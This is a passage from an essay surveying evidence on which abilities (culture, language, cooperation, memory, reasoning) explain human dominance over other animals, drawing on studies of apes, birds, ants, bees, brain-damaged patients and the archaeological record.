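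Other chimpanzees have failed to learn from demonstrations. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary that had not worked out how to make and use sharp stone flakes did not learn how under any of six social conditions. Moore and Tennie (2025), in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*, still hold that untrained apes are generally poor at copying. They add that most words are arbitrary sounds, which a child would be unlikely to produce without copying. So even if people can improve a basket without imitating anyone, they probably can't learn to talk that way. That seems right, and it makes accurate copying important to every skill that people pass on in words.

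### Is human culture open-ended?

The anthropologist Thomas Morgan and his co-author Marcus Feldman accept that other animals have cumulative culture, but argue that only human culture is *open-ended*, meaning that it can go on developing without reaching a limit (Arizona State University, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). They compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways parents pass on more than their genes. A new leafcutter ant queen, for example, takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony's farm. Over millions of years, the farmed fungus has become genetically different from the wild kind. Morgan and Feldman conclude that such systems accumulate changes for a time and then stop.

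Morgan suggests that animal culture stops developing because of how animals think, particularly their difficulty with nested plans. His example of such a plan is making breakfast for his sons. An animal that cannot hold a nested plan in mind cannot learn it from another animal, however closely it watches.

The anthropologist Eli Elster distinguishes two meanings of open-endedness in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* The first is breadth, since animal traditions mostly concern food and mating, while human ones include table manners and space stations. The second is the ability to get past a limit. Chimpanzees could learn from each other which stones are best for cracking nuts, but eventually they would have the best stone a fist can swing. Tying a stone to a stick gets past that limit, and the idea of a handle also improves axes and brushes.

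Elster admits that nobody has worked out how to measure open-endedness, what causes it or whether human culture has limits of its own. The second meaning is especially hard to test. A tradition that has not changed for a century may have reached its limit or may just be changing slowly. Human culture is still growing, but this does not show that it always will.

If Morgan's breakfast argument is right, the difference also lies partly in planning and memory for sequences rather than in learning from others. Open-endedness would then result from other abilities on Carlsmith's list. Flexibility may matter as well, because a species that sticks with whatever works will stop improving early, even if it can copy. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 167 children aged three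 to five were taught a slow way to solve a puzzle and then shown a faster one. Most switched to the faster method, whereas chimpanzees in earlier work had tended to keep to the method they knew.

### Combining calls

Animal signals can carry a good deal of information about food, danger and mates. The main dispute is over whether animals combine signals to make new meanings. In human language, the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they fit together, a property linguists call *compositionality*. In trivial cases the meanings add up, as in "Danger! Come here!" In other cases one part modifies another, as in "bad dancer", which describes someone who dances badly but is not necessarily a bad person.

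In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported that wild bonobos combine calls in both ways. Nobody can ask a bonobo what it means, so they inferred meaning from circumstances:

1. They recorded 735 calls and pairs of calls from 30 bonobos. A pair was two calls within two seconds of each other.
2. For each one, they noted which of 336 features were present, such as what the caller was doing, what happened nearby and how others responded.
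3. A statistical method turned these records into positions on a map, on which calls from similar circumstances lay close together. The average position of each type of call stood for its meaning.
4. They then checked whether each type of pair lay where the meanings of its two calls would predict. If it lay elsewhere, they took this as a sign that one call modified the other.

One pair of calls joined a high hoot, interpreted as "pay attention to me", with a low hoot, interpreted as "I am excited". Together they seemed to mean "pay attention to me, I am in distress". Four types of pair met the standard for compositionality, one of them only trivially.

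In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis on random data in which calls had no connection with circumstances. The analysis still produced at least one significant result in 34.5% of simulations, and in 84.3% when they kept the original pattern of missing entries. They then shuffled the labels on the real calls 10,000 times. In 26% of the shuffles, the types of call were at least as far apart as in the real data, so the original separation could easily have been due to chance. There were also only 5 to 18 recordings for each type of pair.

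This is a serious criticism of the statistics, but it doesn't show that bonobos lack compositionality. The shuffling test checks for any difference in circumstances between types of call. If it can't detect one even between single calls, it may be too weak to detect anything subtler, perhaps because most of the 336 features are unrelated to meaning. For now, the bonobo data are not good evidence for or against compositionality.

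*Compositionality in human and animal communication* (Klinedinst, 2025) raises a different objection, which would apply even if the statistics were sound. Berthet and her colleagues identified no general rule that explains all four combinations, so bonobos might learn or inherit the meaning of each pair as a unit. Human syntax has rules that apply to any suitable word. In "Mary kisses Bill", for example, the first person named does the kissing. With 100 names and 50 verbs like "kiss", this one rule gives 100 × 50 × 99 = 495,000 sentences about two different people, each clear to anyone who knows the 150 words. The bonobo study, by comparison, covered seven single calls and 19 pairs.

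People can also add new words, and the rules for combining words apply to them immediately. Someone who learns what a "mopper" is also understands "bad mopper". Because the rules are recursive, an expression can be of any length.

Understanding a new combination of calls is therefore the best test for animals, and Japanese great tits come closest to passing it. They mob a predator when they hear an alert call followed by a call that attracts other birds. Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues replaced the second call with the willow tit's equivalent, and the birds responded in much the same way. Klinedinst replies that European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of a related American bird that does not live alongside them. The Japanese birds may respond to the willow tit's call because it shares a sound pattern with their own that they recognize from birth, in which case they need no rule for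 combining calls.

Some animals may be able to combine ideas without combining calls. Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues (2022) report in *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)* that baboons could learn to connect a cue with everything that was *not* blue. If that is correct, part of the gap in communication between humans and other animals comes from what animals express rather than what they can think.

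### Cooperation

Chimpanzees know when they need help. In 2006 Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello gave them a tray of food that they could move only by pulling both ends of a rope at once. The chimpanzees unlocked a door to let in a partner more often when the ends were too far apart for one animal to pull than when they could manage alone. With a choice of two partners, they learned to choose the more effective one.

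Chimpanzees also have ways to limit freeloading, or taking a reward that others have worked for. In a study published in 2016, Malini Suchak, Frans de Waal and colleagues gave 11 chimpanzees an apparatus that worked only when two or three of them pulled together. The whole group had access to it, so any of them could push in or steal rewards. Over 94 hours, cooperation was about five times as common as competition. Chimpanzees protested when others stole from them and chose more tolerant partners, and high-ranking animals sometimes intervened against thieves on behalf of others.

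Another experiment suggests that high-ranking animals that break up thefts aren't enforcing a rule. They may have their own reasons, such as reasserting their rank. In 2012 Katrin Riedl and colleagues gave chimpanzees a way to make a thief's stolen food fall out of reach. Dominant chimpanzees used it when the thief had robbed them, but no more than usual when the thief had robbed another chimpanzee, even a relative.

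Researchers can separate ability from willingness by keeping the task the same and changing the incentives, as in the earlier experiment in which chimpanzees cooperated less well over a single pile of food. Willingness also varies with the kind of help. Chimpanzees will often hand a person an out-of-reach object. But when Joan Silk and colleagues let them choose between food for themselves alone and the same food plus a portion for a neighbour, they chose the generous option no more often when a neighbour was there to receive it. A later study by Victoria Horner and colleagues, in which chimpanzees chose between tokens, did find a preference for the generous option.

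Three-year-old children tend to share a reward more equally when they have worked together for it than when they have not worked for it. Chimpanzees do not share more after working together, according to a 2011 comparison by Katharina Hamann and colleagues. Children of about three also object when a puppet breaks the rules of a game they have just learned, even though the mistake does not harm them.

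Rules like these let people cooperate with strangers. A traveller can buy bread from someone they will never see again because both know what money is for, and both expect others to disapprove of theft. Even human foragers interact with far more of their own species than chimpanzees do. Kim Hill and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a man among the Ache, or among the Hadza of East Africa, may see over 300 other men make tools in his lifetime, while a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males. Chimpanzees are usually hostile to neighbouring groups and sometimes kill strangers. Bonobos are more tolerant, and some groups groom and share food with their neighbours, but they have not developed anything like human institutions.

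Differences in motives therefore explain a large part of the gap in cooperation between humans and other animals, but probably not all of it. To cooperate under a shared rule, strangers have to know the rule and know that others know it too, which requires language for most human rules.

### A test with two species of orangutan

Carel van Schaik and others apply a broader version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis to all animals. They argue that learning from others uses many of the same mechanisms as learning alone, so natural selection for one improves the other. If learning from others does make a species more intelligent over time, the more sociable of two closely related species should be better at solving problems alone.

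The two best-known species of orangutan, which separated about a million years ago, suit this test. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans are more sociable and tolerant than Bornean ones and have a wider range of learned skills. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean orangutans in nine European zoos. All were born in zoos, grew up with their mothers and lived in similar conditions, so any differences between the species were more likely to be inborn than differences seen in the wild.

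The tasks included reaching around a barrier for fruit and using sticks and bendable ropes to get honey. The odds that a Sumatran orangutan would solve a given task were more than six times those of a Bornean one. If 30% of Borneans solved a task, for example, about three quarters of Sumatrans would. The sample was small, so the margin of error is wide, from roughly 1.6 to 30 times the odds. Only three animals, all Sumatran, used a rope to reach the honey at the end of a curved channel.

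The Sumatrans were also more cautious and patient. They took longer to taste turquoise mashed potato, and opened fewer lids of the wrong colour after the food had moved. The Borneans were more likely to hit or push the apparatus. Self-control may therefore explain much of the difference, and an animal that watches before it acts will also learn more from others.

The result fits the hypothesis, but two species provide only one comparison, and anything else that differs between the islands could be the cause. Sumatran forests tend to produce more fruit. Brain size could also explain the result, because one Bornean subspecies has a brain about 14% smaller than the Sumatrans', and zoos don't record which subspecies their animals belong to. Among the four macaque species mentioned earlier, the more tolerant ones did no better on physical problems, which counts against the hypothesis. The orangutan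 study is only modest evidence that social learning produces better problem solvers, but it is a reason to test more pairs of species.

### Is the gap wider than in reasoning?

The gap between humans and other animals looks widest in communication. No other species is known to have a system with new words, general rules and recursion, and even the disputed successes involve only pairs of calls. In planning and memory, some animals clearly do part of what people do. In cooperation, chimpanzees come fairly close to young children in coordinating a task but fall far behind in sharing rewards or dealing with strangers.

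The human advantage is plausibly greater in learning from others than in reasoning, but this is not well established. In the puzzle-box study, 43% of children reached the last stage, compared with 3% of chimpanzees, and copying produced the largest gap in the 2007 battery. But children were also about ten times faster than chimpanzees at finding the odd one out, which they did without a demonstrator, and there is no common scale for comparing these differences.

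The comparisons also mix learning, communication and cooperation. Every lesson that the children gave at the puzzle box involved words, so part of their advantage in learning came from better communication. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the box to groups of children who agree not to talk. Imitation and generosity would explain more of the advantage if those children still did much better than chimpanzees, and language would explain more if they did not.

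## What one ability achieves without the others

Humans surpass apes in so many abilities at once that comparing the two cannot show how much difference any one ability makes. To find that out, we need to look at animals that excel at one ability and have little of the others, and at people who have lost one ability, or never had a normal chance to develop it, but have the rest.

### Ants

Ants cooperate on an enormous scale without much individual intelligence. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) combined 489 field studies and estimated that there are almost 20 quadrillion ants, containing about 12 million tonnes of carbon. That is more than all wild birds and mammals combined, and about a fifth of human biomass. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg et al., 2023) later estimated 50 quadrillion ants (range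 10 to 90 quadrillion) in soil and leaf litter alone, but also put their mass at roughly 12 million tonnes of carbon.

Ants also do well on range and on changes to the land. They live in every land biome except the polar regions (Fayle and Klimes, 2022, *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*), and in some places they dig up as much as 13 tonnes of soil per hectare each year. Some ants farm fungi. *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture* (Schultz, Sosa-Calvo and colleagues, 2024) used family trees of 276 ants and 475 fungi to date the start of this farming to about 66 million years ago, when an asteroid impact interrupted photosynthesis and fungi flourished. About 27 million years ago, one of the crops became fully domesticated, meaning it could no longer live without the ants.

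Ants are the hardest case for the view that reasoning is essential to dominance. They have a huge range, great biomass and a large effect on the soil, and some even farm, yet nobody has shown that an ant can explain why its garden grows or plan a better one. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) points out that the most complex decision systems yet described in colonies are simple compared with the circuits in one ant's brain that let her find her way home. This weakens the argument that the colony does the reasoning.

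*The economic origins of ultrasociality* (Gowdy and Krall, 2015) argues that farming, division of labour and the advantages of large groups brought both humans and certain insects to dominate ecosystems. If so, much of human dominance would have an economic cause that can operate in species with very different minds. But only about 250 species of ant farm fungus. The rest hunt, scavenge or tend sap-sucking insects, and they are abundant without farming fungus, so farming can't be the general reason for the success of ants.

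Ants also fall further behind humans when compared species by species. Their 12 million tonnes of carbon are spread across more than 15,700 named species and subspecies, an average of about 760 tonnes each. The single human species contains about 60 million tonnes, nearly 80,000 times as much. Ants spread across the world by evolving into thousands of species, as other animals do.

Ants took about 39 million years to go from their first farms to a domesticated crop. People have domesticated a huge variety of crops in about 11,000 years of farming, whereas large-scale ant farming seems to have required growing dependence on a single lineage of fungus, according to *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis*.

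*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which ants and people, alone and in groups, faced a new puzzle. They had to manoeuvre a T-shaped load through narrow openings. Groups of ants did better than single ants because they kept pushing in one direction for longer and so repeated fewer mistakes. A group of people who could talk to one another did about as well as its average member, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. Ofer Feinerman, one of the researchers, told Nautilus for *The Collective Power of Ants* that one person still found the puzzle easier than a large group of ants did.

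Ants show that an animal lineage can reach great numbers, spread widely and reshape the ground without human-like reasoning. They don't show that a single species could do so in 300,000 years, or that it could change its methods on purpose. Reasoning may explain humans' speed and flexibility, but so may culture, and we can't tell which from ants.

### Bees, caching birds and crows

Honeybees are among the few animals that can tell one another about a place none of the listeners can see. A bee that has found a good patch of flowers returns to the hive and runs in a straight line across the vertical comb, waggling her body. *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance* explains that the angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun, and that a longer run means a greater distance. If she runs 30 degrees to the right of vertical, the food is 30 degrees to the right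 of the sun.

Birds that store food have an equally striking memory. In tests, some remember over 100 hiding places for several months, according to Bräuer and colleagues, and a Clark's nutcracker in the wild uses several thousand in a season. Great tits, which do not store food, can remember where they saw a marsh tit hide it.

New Caledonian crows make tools and solve many physical problems, so they are a good test of whether animals that are skilled with objects are also skilled at working with partners. In *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition*, Jelbert, Singh and colleagues (2015) put two crows in neighbouring cages with a clear box between them. Dropping a stone through a hole in the box released food on both sides, but one bird had the stone and only the other could reach the hole. All 12 crows started passing the stone within 21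 trials, which looks like cooperation.

To test whether the crows understood the partner's role, the team gave six of them a second box that a bird could work alone. It held dog food, while the shared box held meat, which they preferred. Each crow had one stone per trial, and in half the trials the neighbouring cage was empty. A crow that understood the task should have passed the stone when it had a partner and used the second box when it didn't. None of the six did. On average, they passed the stone in 6 of 20 trials with a partner and 4.7 of 20 without one, a difference that could easily be chance. On the first trial after each change of condition, before they could learn from the result, they passed it equally often with and without a partner.

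Jelbert and her colleagues think the birds were repeating their training. They had learned to drop stones into the hole, so they put the stone as near to it as they could, which happened to be within the other bird's reach. The crows also took no notice of unfairness, and some kept passing the stone when the partner got 25 times as much food as they did.

Six birds is a small sample, and one that understood might yet turn up. Bräuer and her colleagues suggest that crows, which live in family groups, may cooperate more readily with relatives. The results give this little support. The three crows that the team had paired with probable relatives in the first task passed the stone 4, 0 and 0 times when a partner was present, while the other three passed it 11, 6 and 15 times. (This assumes that the pairs stayed the same.)

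Chimpanzees, by contrast, fetch a partner when they need one, and elephants wait up to 45 seconds for a partner to arrive. An animal can evidently reason well about tools without understanding partners. This is evidence against any theory in which better reasoning about objects automatically improves cooperation, but not against Pinker's theory, in which know-how and cooperation make each other more useful once an animal has some of both.

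Judged by the measures of dominance set out at the start, only the ants come anywhere near humans:

| Animal | Strong ability | Range | Biomass | Effect on surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | Cooperation | All land except polar regions | About a fifth of humans' | Large |
| Western honeybee | Communicating location | Wide, partly because people keep it | Small | Pollinates many plants |
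| Clark's nutcracker | Memory for places | Mountains of western North America | Tiny | Plants pines from seeds it leaves behind |
| New Caledonian crow | Tool use | A few Pacific islands | Tiny | Slight |

None of them deliberately controls its environment on any scale. Leafcutter ants do in a sense decide what happens to their fungus, but there is no sign that they intend to.

Animals such as bees and nutcrackers have only domain-specific versions of communication and memory, so they don't show that either ability is worth little by itself. A bee can use its dance to point out flowers or a place to nest, but not to explain how to open a difficult flower. As far as anyone knows, a nutcracker cannot use its memory for seeds to learn a 14-step recipe. People who think memory or communication made humans dominant mean an ability that works on many kinds of problem, and no animal seems to have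 such an ability at a human level while remaining ape-like in everything else.

### People who have lost language

Brain damage provides the opposite case, in which one ability is missing. People with *aphasia* have lost some or all of their language, usually because of a stroke. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain and very poor grammar. They had trouble with sentences in which only word order shows who did what to whom. Yet they could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and they handled order correctly in arithmetic, where 5 − 9 differs from 9 − 5. They could also solve problems with brackets, which are nested rather like the parts of a complex sentence.

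Other kinds of reasoning can survive severe aphasia too. In 2000 Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a man with the condition passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding false beliefs. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed such cases, along with brain scans, in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). They conclude that adults do not need language for any form of thought researchers have tested, and that its main use is to pass on knowledge. With one co-author, Piantadosi also proposed the capacity theory, which does not require language to be the source of human reasoning.

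A few clear cases show that adults can reason well with almost no grammar, but other evidence suggests that people often use words to help them reason. Juliana Baldo and colleagues found in 2005 that stroke patients with worse language also tended to do worse on a card-sorting task in which they had to discover a changing rule. That correlation may only mean that larger strokes damage more abilities. But people without brain damage also did worse on the task when they had to keep repeating a word aloud, which interferes with silent speech, and this result is harder to dismiss.

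### People who have lost memory

The best-known patient with amnesia, Henry Molaison, had surgery for epilepsy in 1953 that removed parts of both temporal lobes. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. His IQ two years later was 112, slightly above his score before the operation, and he could hold an ordinary conversation, though he soon forgot it. In 2007 Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues tested two people who could not recall any event from their own lives. Both could work out what others were thinking or feeling as well as other people could.

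People can therefore lose their memory for events and still reason, use language and understand other minds. But these patients kept their vocabulary, their knowledge of facts and the working memory needed to follow a sentence to its end, and nobody could reason at length with none of these. Planning and imagination are less clearly spared, because such patients have trouble thinking about their own future.

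Amnesia that begins in childhood is more informative, because the patient has had less time to use memory to build other abilities. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose brain damage dated from birth, age four and age nine. They could not reliably remember what had happened during the day, but all three went to ordinary schools and learned to speak, read and write at roughly normal levels. A child can apparently develop language and factual knowledge with very poor memory for events, at least when parents and teachers repeat things.

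### Children without a language to learn

Some deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, so they grow up with no language they can perceive. Many invent their own gestures, known as *homesign*. Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four such children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children combined gestures in a consistent order, often naming an object before the action done to it, and some strings of gestures expressed more than one idea. The two groups' gestures resembled each other more than they resembled those of the children's mothers.

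Deaf children who invent homesign show that a child can begin building structured communication without a language to copy. Homesign is weaker evidence about whether abilities are separate in an adult brain, because these children have not lost any. Without the experience of learning a language, the human tendency to create one takes them some way, but well short of a full language.

In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four adult homesigners in Nicaragua who held jobs and used money. The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but above three the number was often only approximately right. They had the same trouble when asked to lay out as many objects as they saw. They had not learned to count, even though they lived among people who did. This fits the earlier evidence from Nicaragua that signs for thinking and knowing help people predict mistaken actions.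 It suggests that some ways of thinking depend on having learned the right words or signs, although an adult who has learned them can lose grammar and still do arithmetic.

### From one person to a whole population

Varley's patients learned arithmetic as children from people who explained it to them, and they live in a society where other people still talk, run shops and treat strokes. Their cases show what an adult brain can still do after losing language, but they are almost no evidence of what a species that never had language would have achieved. The lost explorers are a similar case, since they had grown up learning from their own culture.

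A made-up calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose everyone lost language tomorrow but kept all their other skills, and each generation could pass on only 80% of its skills by demonstration, with the rest never rediscovered. The first generation would look like Varley's patients, with its reasoning and know-how intact, so testing it would not reveal the coming loss. After ten generations, only about 11% of the original skills would remain.

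Studying individuals can also lead us to underestimate what people can do without a particular ability, because a group may find a substitute that one person cannot. From the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had each used their own homesigns. The children began to share signs, and younger pupils who joined them developed these into a language with a much richer grammar than the homesigns had.

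The ideal evidence would come from a population that had lacked one ability for generations but was otherwise like its neighbours. No human society lacks language, memory or cooperation, so the closest cases are societies without a particular mental tool. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues reported that the Pirahã, an Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers, not even for one. They could match a row of objects exactly while it was in view, but made mistakes when they had to remember the quantity. Lacking number words limited them in this specific way but did not stop them from living successfully in the rainforest. But they could learn such words, so this is evidence about a missing piece of culture rather than a missing ability.

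Researchers can disrupt honeybees' dance communication and measure the effect on foraging. Bees use gravity to set the angle of their dance, so in a dark hive laid on its side, with the combs horizontal, they dance in random directions that no longer show where the food is. *Combined effects of waggle dance communication and landscape heterogeneity* describes a test of this kind with 24 colonies. Colonies without useful directions collected 40% less pollen, but their change in weight, which was used to measure nectar intake, was not reliably different. *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees* notes that earlier experiments had seldom found any clear loss of food. Bees can also find flowers by following a scent that a dancer carries or by returning to a place they already know. The dance is essential, however, for choosing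 a new nest site.

Even these experiments have a problem similar to the one with patients. In *Dancing Bees Improve Colony Foraging Success as Long-Term Benefits Outweigh Short-Term Costs*, Schürch and Grüter (2014) point out that many of them switched the same colonies back and forth between useful and useless dances. A bee that has learned of a good patch may keep visiting it for days, so a colony continues to benefit from old directions after the new ones have become meaningless. In their computer simulations, which could track long-term effects, directions helped in almost every kind of environment. Stored knowledge could hide the value of communication far more in a person, who has a lifetime of it rather than a few days' worth.

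### What follows for each sense of "explain"

These cases bear differently on the four things people might mean when they say that an ability explains human dominance.

Animals that excel at one ability count most clearly against the claim that a single ability is sufficient for dominance, at least in its narrow form. Some have an excellent memory for places, some give directions and some use tools, yet all of them are far from dominant. Cooperation took ants much further, but unlike humans they succeeded through thousands of species over tens of millions of years. The real test would be an ape with human language or human cooperation and no other new ability, but there has never been one to observe.

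Whether an ability is necessary depends on the outcome in question. Reasoning is not necessary for a wide range, a large biomass or farming, since ants have achieved all three without it. It is necessary for deliberate control, but partly by definition, because nobody can control something deliberately without some idea of what their actions will do. The patients show that an adult can reason without much grammar. But people who call language necessary usually mean that a species without it could not have come to dominate, and evidence from these patients doesn't settle that.

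The idea that each ability adds a fixed share fits the evidence poorly. Even among honeybees, the dance helps little or not at all with collecting nectar but a great deal with choosing a nest. Human communication has many more uses, so its value presumably varies at least as much, depending on what people know and whom they can tell.

The remaining claim is that abilities *multiply* one another's effects. This fits the homesigners, who developed far more from their talent for inventing signs once they had others to sign with, and it fits birds, which gain little from a single outstanding ability. But a proper test would compare apes, humans, apes with one human ability, and humans who have always lacked that ability, and the last two don't exist. The nutcrackers substitute for the apes with one human ability and the stroke patients for the humans without it, but neither is a close match.

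## Did dominance arrive when the abilities did?

No living animal has an ape's mind plus a single human ability, but many extinct species were intermediate between apes and people. Researchers can date the bones and tools of these *hominins* (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). If an ability explains human dominance by itself, dominance should have followed fairly soon after the ability appeared.

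### The order of events

*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the dates of early tools, and *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) dates the growth of the brain. The table's data on brain volume come from *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, on the spread across the world from *The cultural niche*, and on the start of farming from *The archaeology of climate change*. Population figures before 1800 are very rough.

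| Years ago | Change in the human line | Numbers, range or effect on other species |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools | Known only from Africa; numbers unknown |
| 2.0–1.5 million | Brains grow from 500–750 ml in early *Homo* to 900–1,150 ml in *Homo erectus*; first handaxes | *Homo erectus* reaches Eurasia |
| 1.8–1.0 million | First use of fire | No known change |
| 700,000–600,000 | Brains start growing again; toolmaking takes more steps | Africa and the milder parts of Eurasia |
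| 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* | Africa |
| 130,000–70,000 | Beads and engraved ochre become more common | Early migrants from Africa leave few or no living descendants |
| 70,000–50,000 | No single new technology | People use more of Africa's forests and deserts, then spread into Eurasia |
| 45,000–13,000 | Clothing and shelter for extreme cold | Australia, the Arctic and South America; many large animals die out, though how far people caused this is disputed |
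| 12,000 | Farming | Perhaps 1 to 10 million people |
| 200 | Industry | 1 billion people, now over 8 billion; wild mammals have lost about 70% of their total weight since the 1850s |

Some of these dates cover more than one achievement. "Control of fire", for example, includes both using fire and making it, which hominins learned much later. Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, studied small bones that owls had left on the floor of a deep cave in South Africa. They tested the bones under blue light, which makes burnt bone glow. All 32 white and grey bones they tested from a layer between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old were burnt, and a wildfire would not have reached so far inside. Hominins probably carried fire in from outside and tended it until it went out. The oldest likely hearths, in Israel, are about 780,000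 years old.

Researchers also disagree about how the brain grew. Gingerich finds two periods of growth separated by about 800,000 years of little change. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues analysed 285 skulls and found gradual growth within each species, faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals (*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, 2024). Gingerich treats the human line as one long series, whereas Püschel and colleagues separate changes within a species from differences between species and allow for body size.

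### Counting the steps in a stone tool

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (2024), Paige and Perreault tried to date the start of cumulative culture by counting the steps in making stone tools. A step is a distinct kind of operation, such as hitting a stone with a hammerstone, turning it, or shaping one face before striking a flake from it. Repeating an operation does not add a step.

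Interpreting the counts requires knowing how complex a tool can be without knowledge built up over generations. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022) explains how to set this baseline. Chimpanzees crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two steps. Those that make brush-tipped sticks to fish for termites use up to six steps, though perhaps no single chimpanzee performs all of them. In an experiment, people struck stones skilfully but chose at random where to strike. They produced objects that looked like handaxes and other planned tools, using as many as five steps.

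The counts below come from Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Made by apes, by beginners or by random striking | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years old | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years old | 4–7 |
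| Less than 600,000 years old | 5–18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins were relying on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. But two years earlier, Paige had used much the same method in a dissertation and put the date at about two million years ago. The difference depends largely on how to interpret a few early tools. One from Uganda, about 1.8 million years old, took seven steps to make, just one more than the termite sticks.

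The dissertation's sample is also uneven, with only 12 toolmaking sequences from before about 800,000 years ago and 28 from then until the end of the last ice age. The longest sequence in a larger sample will usually be longer, even if toolmaking has not changed. But the median also doubled, from 5 steps to 10, which sample size alone would not explain. The increase is therefore probably real, but its date is uncertain. Alex Mesoudi adds in Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures may have become complex earlier and left no trace.

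Other measures of technology rose at different times. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, point out that toolmakers got steadily more cutting edge from each kilogram of stone until the Neanderthals' time, but gained little after that. The greatest distance people moved stone grew about a hundredfold, reaching several hundred kilometres by the coldest part of the last ice age. An earlier paper, *Complexity and technological evolution*, concluded that no data set then available could properly test whether technology grows more complex.

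### The lag argument

The first members of our species, who lived 300,000 years ago, had brains about as large as ours. The migration that gave people outside Africa most of their ancestry began only about 50,000 years ago, and farming began about 12,000 years ago, 96% of the way through our species' history. If a modern brain were enough for dominance, it is hard to see why dominance took so long.

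This is an argument against individual ability as a *sufficient* cause of dominance. A modern brain may still have been necessary, and it may have made a great difference once other conditions were in place.

The failure of earlier migrations strengthens the argument. *Homo sapiens* had reached south-west Asia by about 125,000 years ago, but those migrants contributed little or nothing to the ancestry of living people. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues, 2025) examines what had changed by the time of the later migration. It matches 479 dated layers at African archaeological sites with reconstructions of the climate and vegetation at the time, then compares a model in which people always favoured the same conditions with one in which their preferences could change.

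The model with changing preferences fitted better in 91 of 100 runs. From about 70,000 years ago, people made more use of both forests and deserts, so those who later left Africa were already used to a wide variety of habitats. Hallett and colleagues do not know what caused this expansion, but they doubt it was a particular invention or a sudden gain in mental ability, because symbols and complex weapons are older.

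Brain size explains the last 12,000 years even less well. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that the average for our species peaked at 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age, while the usual estimate for people today is about 1,350 ml. Human control of the planet therefore grew fastest when brains were, if anything, shrinking.

### Other explanations for the delay

**Ability may have kept changing.** Ability depends on more than brain size, and in 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that the human brain reached its present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, close to the time of the expansion. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* proposes another way to look for such changes, by dating the genetic variants associated with mental traits. This method can find only variants that still differ among living people,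 so it would miss a change that everyone now shares.

There is also good reason to doubt that any major ability appeared so late. The ancestors of the Khoe-San peoples of southern Africa began to separate from those of other living people well over 100,000 years ago. Yet all human populations have language, make plans and can learn one another's skills. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors could already do these things, although mixing between populations could have spread an ability that appeared later.

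Growth at a constant rate cannot explain the delay, although compounding growth does look slow at first. If the population had grown by the same percentage every year from 10,000 people 300,000 years ago to 8 billion today, it would have doubled about every 15,000 years. There would have been over 4 billion people when farming began, but the real number was probably no more than 10 million.

The growth rate itself must therefore have risen. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that it would rise if more people produced more inventions and those inventions supported more people. Dominance could then have come long after the abilities did, without any further change in them. But Kremer's account supports the lag argument more than it answers it, because it attributes much of human dominance to population and accumulated knowledge.

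**Climate may have delayed farming.** Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the last ice age was too dry and changeable for farming, and that low carbon dioxide made plants grow poorly. Several peoples took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the ice age's end, which is good evidence that climate mattered. But an earlier warm period, about 125,000 years ago, lasted for more than 10,000 years and nobody is known to have farmed then, so something besides the climate must have changed in between.

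Old sites have had more time to erode, so early people may have been more numerous and inventive than the thin record suggests. Similarly, Key uses the spacing of known sites to estimate that hominins began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the oldest tools yet found.

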